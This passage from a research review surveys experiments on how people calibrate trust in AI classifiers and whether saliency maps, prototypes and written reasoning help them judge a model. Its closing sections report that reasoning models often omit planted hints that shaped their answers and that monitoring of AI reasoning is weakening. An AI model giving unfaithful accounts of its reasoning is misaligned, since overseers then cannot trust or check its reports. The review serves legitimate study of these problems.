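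The set of pictures explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well people's trust was calibrated, while the introduction explained about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But the set of pictures could explain all the variation even if nobody noticed anything. Suppose everyone gives every prediction a rating of 70. If the classifier is right on 70 per cent of one set and 50 per cent of another, people with the first set will look perfectly calibrated and those with the second will be 20 points out. When Ventura and colleagues analysed the trust ratings without comparing them with the classifier's performance, the set of pictures explained only 6.4 per cent of the variation. People did respond to what they saw, but much of the 31 per cent probably arose because they didn't respond enough.

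People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 pictures. Average trust fell by about three points, and this trend was no longer significant when the analysis took the introductions into account. But participants never found out which predictions were right, so they could learn only from clues such as a low reliability score next to a confident prediction. In the speed-dating experiments, by contrast, a single screen of feedback changed how often people followed the model. The skin-cancer experiment therefore shows that exposure without feedback does little. Someone who checks a mole with a phone app and never has a biopsy also gets no feedback.

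### Radiologists

Laypeople know little that would help them judge a classifier's opinion of a mole, and those in the experiment faced no serious consequences for being wrong. Experts might be better at spotting a system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. All ten suggestions in a practice round were right, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right grade.

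| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, though the most experienced group had only five radiologists, and even they chose the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They relied too much on the system despite having the skill to catch its errors. The practice round may have contributed, because all of the system's suggestions in it were correct. The radiologists also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

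Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities for various conditions. On average the probabilities did not make their diagnoses more accurate, though access to the patient's clinical history did. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but they gave its output too little weight compared with their own judgement.

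The radiologists also treated their own reading and the system's output as independent evidence. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of disease. A shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 3 to 1, and the system's output alone would raise them to 4 to 1. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 12 to 1. But if the system is responding to the same shadow, its output adds much less, and the correct odds may be barely above 4 to 1. A person can therefore underrate a system in general and still become overconfident whenever it agrees with her. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give a case either to the radiologist or to the system than to have one assist the other.

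Radiologists relied too much on the system in the experiment that gave them a suggested grade, and too little in the one that gave them a probability. The format could explain the difference, because a tired radiologist can simply accept a grade but still has to turn a probability into a decision. In both experiments, the radiologists' reliance did not follow the system's reliability on the case at hand.

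The MASAI trial, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, avoided part of this problem by how it organised the work. Software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores and two read those with the highest, whereas two read every mammogram in the comparison group. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among about 106,000 women, screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial involved real patients and real stakes, but it measured the result of the whole arrangement, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists judged when to believe the software.

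### Teams of people and models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together performed the same task. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people had to make a decision, while tasks in which they created something, such as a text, showed signs of gains.

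Teams of a person and an AI tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the income experiment, in which there was no group of cases where people could improve on the model. The pattern comes from comparing different experiments, though, so other differences between the tasks might explain it. Anthis and colleagues attribute the teams' poor results partly to people's failure to respond appropriately to errors.

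The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and their models were much weaker than those of late 2026. If the pattern holds, people's corrections will do harm more often as models improve. Better models also make it harder to learn from experience when to correct them. The speed-dating participants judged a model by 20 cases and saw it make several mistakes. Someone who checks 20 answers from a model that is right 99 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. With a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, the chance is still 54 per cent. Most users of either model would therefore see no mistakes, although the second model makes three times as many as the first.

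## Experiments on whether explanations help people to judge a model

People who rarely see a model make a mistake could still learn when to doubt it if they knew what its answers depended on. For example, if a picture showed that hospital A's classifier responded to the scanner's mark, the staff would know which product they had. This works only if the explanation describes the model correctly and people draw the right conclusion from it.

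### How a saliency map is made

The simplest saliency maps use gradients. For each pixel, a program calculates how much the score for a category would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, and it marks the pixels with the largest effects. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of how this can fail. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

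Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the picture with a baseline, usually an all-black picture. A program turns the baseline gradually into the actual picture and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. If x is the picture, x′ the baseline and F the score, the contribution of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the picture.

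For example, a picture might have only two pixels, both with brightness 1, and a score F = x₁x₂. The baseline is (0, 0). The gradient for the first pixel is x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the straight line from the baseline to the picture, so its average is one half. Multiplying this average by the pixel's change in brightness, 1 − 0, gives a contribution of one half. The second pixel likewise contributes one half. The two contributions add up to 1, which is the picture's score minus the baseline's score of 0. Contributions always add up to this difference.

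A different rule, F = (x₁ + x₂)/2, gives the same map for this picture. But if the first pixel goes dark, the product falls to 0, while the average falls only to one half. The map correctly shows that both pixels matter, but not whether the network requires both to be bright or averages them.

The map also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the picture always gets zero, so the map for a classifier that relied on black ink could give the ink no credit. Reasonable methods can also disagree. If the score is the smaller of two pixel values, 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the pixel with value 1, while another standard method gives each pixel half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results is somewhat subjective, but they also argue that a few sensible conditions single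 out their method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to that claim, but that other sets of conditions do single it out within a class of methods.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The experiment that did most to raise hopes for explanations used LIME, a method that hides different parts of a picture and fits a simple formula to the changes in the model's output. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom.

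Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course, saw ten of the classifier's predictions. The classifier was wrong about a wolf without snow and a husky with snow, and right about the other eight pictures. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which marked the snow, and answered again.

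| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers had planted the flaw, and it was easy to see. Almost half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. The experiment had no control group that answered the questions twice without explanations, so a second look at the pictures may also have helped. And because the students judged only a bad classifier, the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped them tell good classifiers from bad ones or just made them more suspicious.

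Another experiment in the same paper did include a better model. Participants without expertise in machine learning chose between two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One scored 94.0 per cent on the held-out test but only 57.3 per cent on new web pages, because it relied on things like authors' names. The other scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent. Although the worse classifier had the higher test score, most people who saw explanations picked the better one. Here too, though, anyone could see that an author's name was a bad reason for classifying a text.

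### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A saliency map can look convincing even if it reveals nothing about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Replacing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change.

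Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. But maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient method that discards negative gradients while working back through the network, stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a network.

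With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several groups of layers had lost their learned weights, although the signs of the contributions no longer matched the original ones. The outline remains because the method multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture shows through even if the gradients are meaningless. People who judge such a map by eye could easily mistake it for a good explanation.

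Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that the result of the scrambling test depends on the task. That 2021 study used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation marked the relevant object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. When a picture contains a single object, a map may have little else to mark, so an unchanged map is weaker evidence against the method than it first appears. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. The circuit analyses of modular addition were a stronger test,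 because researchers changed the computation and checked that the answers changed as predicted.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The students who judged the wolf classifier could recognise snow as a bad reason, but users of a medical classifier may not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three kinds of shortcut in training pictures: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. One network estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, and every training X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag. The researchers called a network faulty if adding the shortcut changed its answer to the category paired with it in training more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

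On pictures with a tag, the faulty networks' maps usually marked it, but so did the maps of normal networks, which hardly used the tag. The researchers compared the maps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For a task with dog breeds, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one. A user who saw the tag marked would therefore have had no good reason to reject either network. None of the map-making methods reliably revealed the blur.

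They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible shortcuts. The explanations were saliency maps, the training pictures that most influenced the classifier's answer, or scores for how much named concepts, such as a tag, affected that answer. The table gives the median ratings.

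| | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The explanations had some effect, because people without a warning rated the faulty classifier 3 instead of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people rejected the classifier only when they had both a warning and concept scores. The method can score a concept only after someone has thought of it, so it works best for shortcuts that people already suspect.

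*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some explanations may succeed. But a person with no second model for comparison may still miss a difference that a program can measure between two sets of maps.

### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

Developers have to find a model's shortcuts, but most users have to decide whether to accept a particular answer. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people do this. (A different Kim and colleagues trained networks on sameness.) They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. Most of the studies used pictures of birds, which few people can identify by species, and left out the species' names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

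In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. Two of the four explanation methods produced maps. These were Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the picture. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of the picture with patches from training pictures.

| | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
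|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Someone who used Grad-CAM to judge equal numbers of right and wrong predictions would be correct about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so people may have tended to accept predictions regardless of the explanations.

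A harder task avoided that problem by having participants compare explanations for four possible answers and choose the right one. When the network's answer was right, people using Grad-CAM chose it 71.2 per cent of the time. When the network was wrong, which is when users most need help, they chose the right answer only 26.4 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Participants still wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

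In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) set a different goal, that people should understand a model well enough to predict its answers, including its mistakes. In each of three sessions, their 1,150 participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without explanations. While studying, some participants saw saliency maps, some saw no maps, and some saw maps that had nothing to do with the model. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the model's answer after the last session.

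| | Wolves and huskies | Two families of leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a picture. Over all three sessions, it helped people significantly with both the wolves and the leaves, while Grad-CAM helped significantly only with the wolves. The wolf result is much better evidence than the original study because this experiment had control groups. The model was wrong about half the pictures shown, so people could not succeed just by recognising the animals.

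None of the six methods that Colin and colleagues tested helped people with the foxes. They suggest that this is because a map shows where the model gets its evidence but not what the evidence is. A viewer can guess the rule if the map marks snow, but if it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the rule could concern their shape, colour or size. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the marked regions of the two categories looked more alike. Three tasks are too few to rule out other causes, but the explanation fits the two-pixel example, in which two different rules produced the same map. Standard measures of how faithfully a map reflects the model did not predict whether it would help people.

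### When explanations persuade

An explanation can make an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked for this effect in 1,626 people, who judged reviews of beer or books, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

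On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent, while people who saw the model's answer and its confidence, but no explanation, reached 89 per cent. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model's answer left accuracy almost unchanged, at 88 per cent. On the other tasks, too, explanations brought no significant gain over confidence scores.

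On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer had two opposite effects that the averages don't show: it made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped people do about 5 per cent better when the model was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the model was unsure. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

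A person wrote the explanations for the law questions, including a plausible argument for each wrong choice. These explanations contained no information about how the model had reached its answer, so that part of the experiment shows how people respond to a good argument rather than to an accurate description of a model.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of examining each one, so they tried to make people think harder. They showed 199 participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system, which was right 75 per cent of the time, gave advice with explanations. Some participants saw both immediately. The others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The researchers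 call these obstacles cognitive forcing. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the advice was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no advice. Forcing did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that people lost nearly as much accuracy by rejecting right advice as they gained by rejecting wrong advice. Having people decide before they saw the advice had no significant advantage over making them wait for it or click to see it. Everyone subjected to forcing also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation contributed anything. People who enjoy hard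 thinking benefited most. People tended to like a system less the better they did when its advice was wrong.

More recent studies of users have had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. All of the gain came from people accepting right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes the effects of explanations as mixed. In one study of image classification, implausible explanations led people to underestimate the system's accuracy.

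Many studies still don't measure whether explanations help people judge a model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. These ratings can't show whether the trust was deserved. In the skin-cancer experiment by Ventura and colleagues, everyone saw a saliency map, so the results can't show what effect the maps had.

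Explanations seem to help people more when people can check them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connect a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis behind them. With citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate in one experiment and incorrect claims as less accurate in another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) had people assess claims with an AI system's help. The results did not support its main prediction, that explaining the system's uncertainty would help people most in deciding whether to agree. But some participants found errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence. A saliency map gives users nothing comparable to check against, since it doesn't show what the right reason would look like.

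### Networks built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin argues for understandable models, and she helped to develop one for classifying pictures, ProtoPNet. It learns ten prototypes, small patches of training pictures, for each of 200 bird species. To classify a bird in a new picture, it finds the region most similar to each prototype, then adds up the weighted similarity scores for each species. Its explanation, for example that the bird's wing looks like a wing in a training picture, is therefore part of the calculation.

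The weakness of these explanations is that the network measures similarity in its own internal numbers, which need not match what people mean by similar. A user may see two striped wings while the network has matched something else in the same two patches. According to Kim and colleagues, Hoffmann and others demonstrated this mismatch and showed that someone could exploit it. When participants in the HIVE studies rated the matches themselves, their ratings had almost no relation to ProtoTree's scores (a correlation of 0.06) and no significant agreement with ProtoPNet's.

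*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE treated these networks unfairly because it hid their similarity scores, asked people for finely graded ratings of vague qualities, and showed the prototypes in a way that did not follow the network's own procedure. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because people in their pilot studies struggled with the details. The full explanation of a single ProtoPNet answer includes ten prototypes with their source pictures, maps, scores and weights.

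BagNet makes a map for each category, adds up the values in each map and picks the category with the highest total. People should therefore be able to read its answer off the maps, with no similarity scores to misread. Given maps for four bird species, participants identified the network's answer 50.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong. Designers can still make sure that such maps depend on the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight-scrambling test to a transformer built to show what each patch contributes, and the transformer's maps changed greatly, as they should.

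### Explanations in words

The stated reasons from a reasoning model seem better than a map because they can identify the evidence, such as the shape of the fox's ears. But they help a user judge the answer only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually produced it.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If adding the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, the hint had evidently influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. A reader would usually have seen an argument about the question but no mention of the hint.

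Planted hints, like the planted snow, are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and argues differently each time. For example, if it says yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, its arguments probably did not determine its answers. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

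Researchers can also cut a model's reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that did this with Claude models, and concludes from such work that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning. A result for one model on one kind of question may therefore not hold for another. In Beger and colleagues' check on ConceptARC, the answer grids nearly always agreed with the stated rules, but that agreement can't prove that the rules produced the grids.

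The models in Chen's experiment date from early 2025, and later models may state their reasons more or less often. Monitors typically review an AI system's written reasoning as well as its actions. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.
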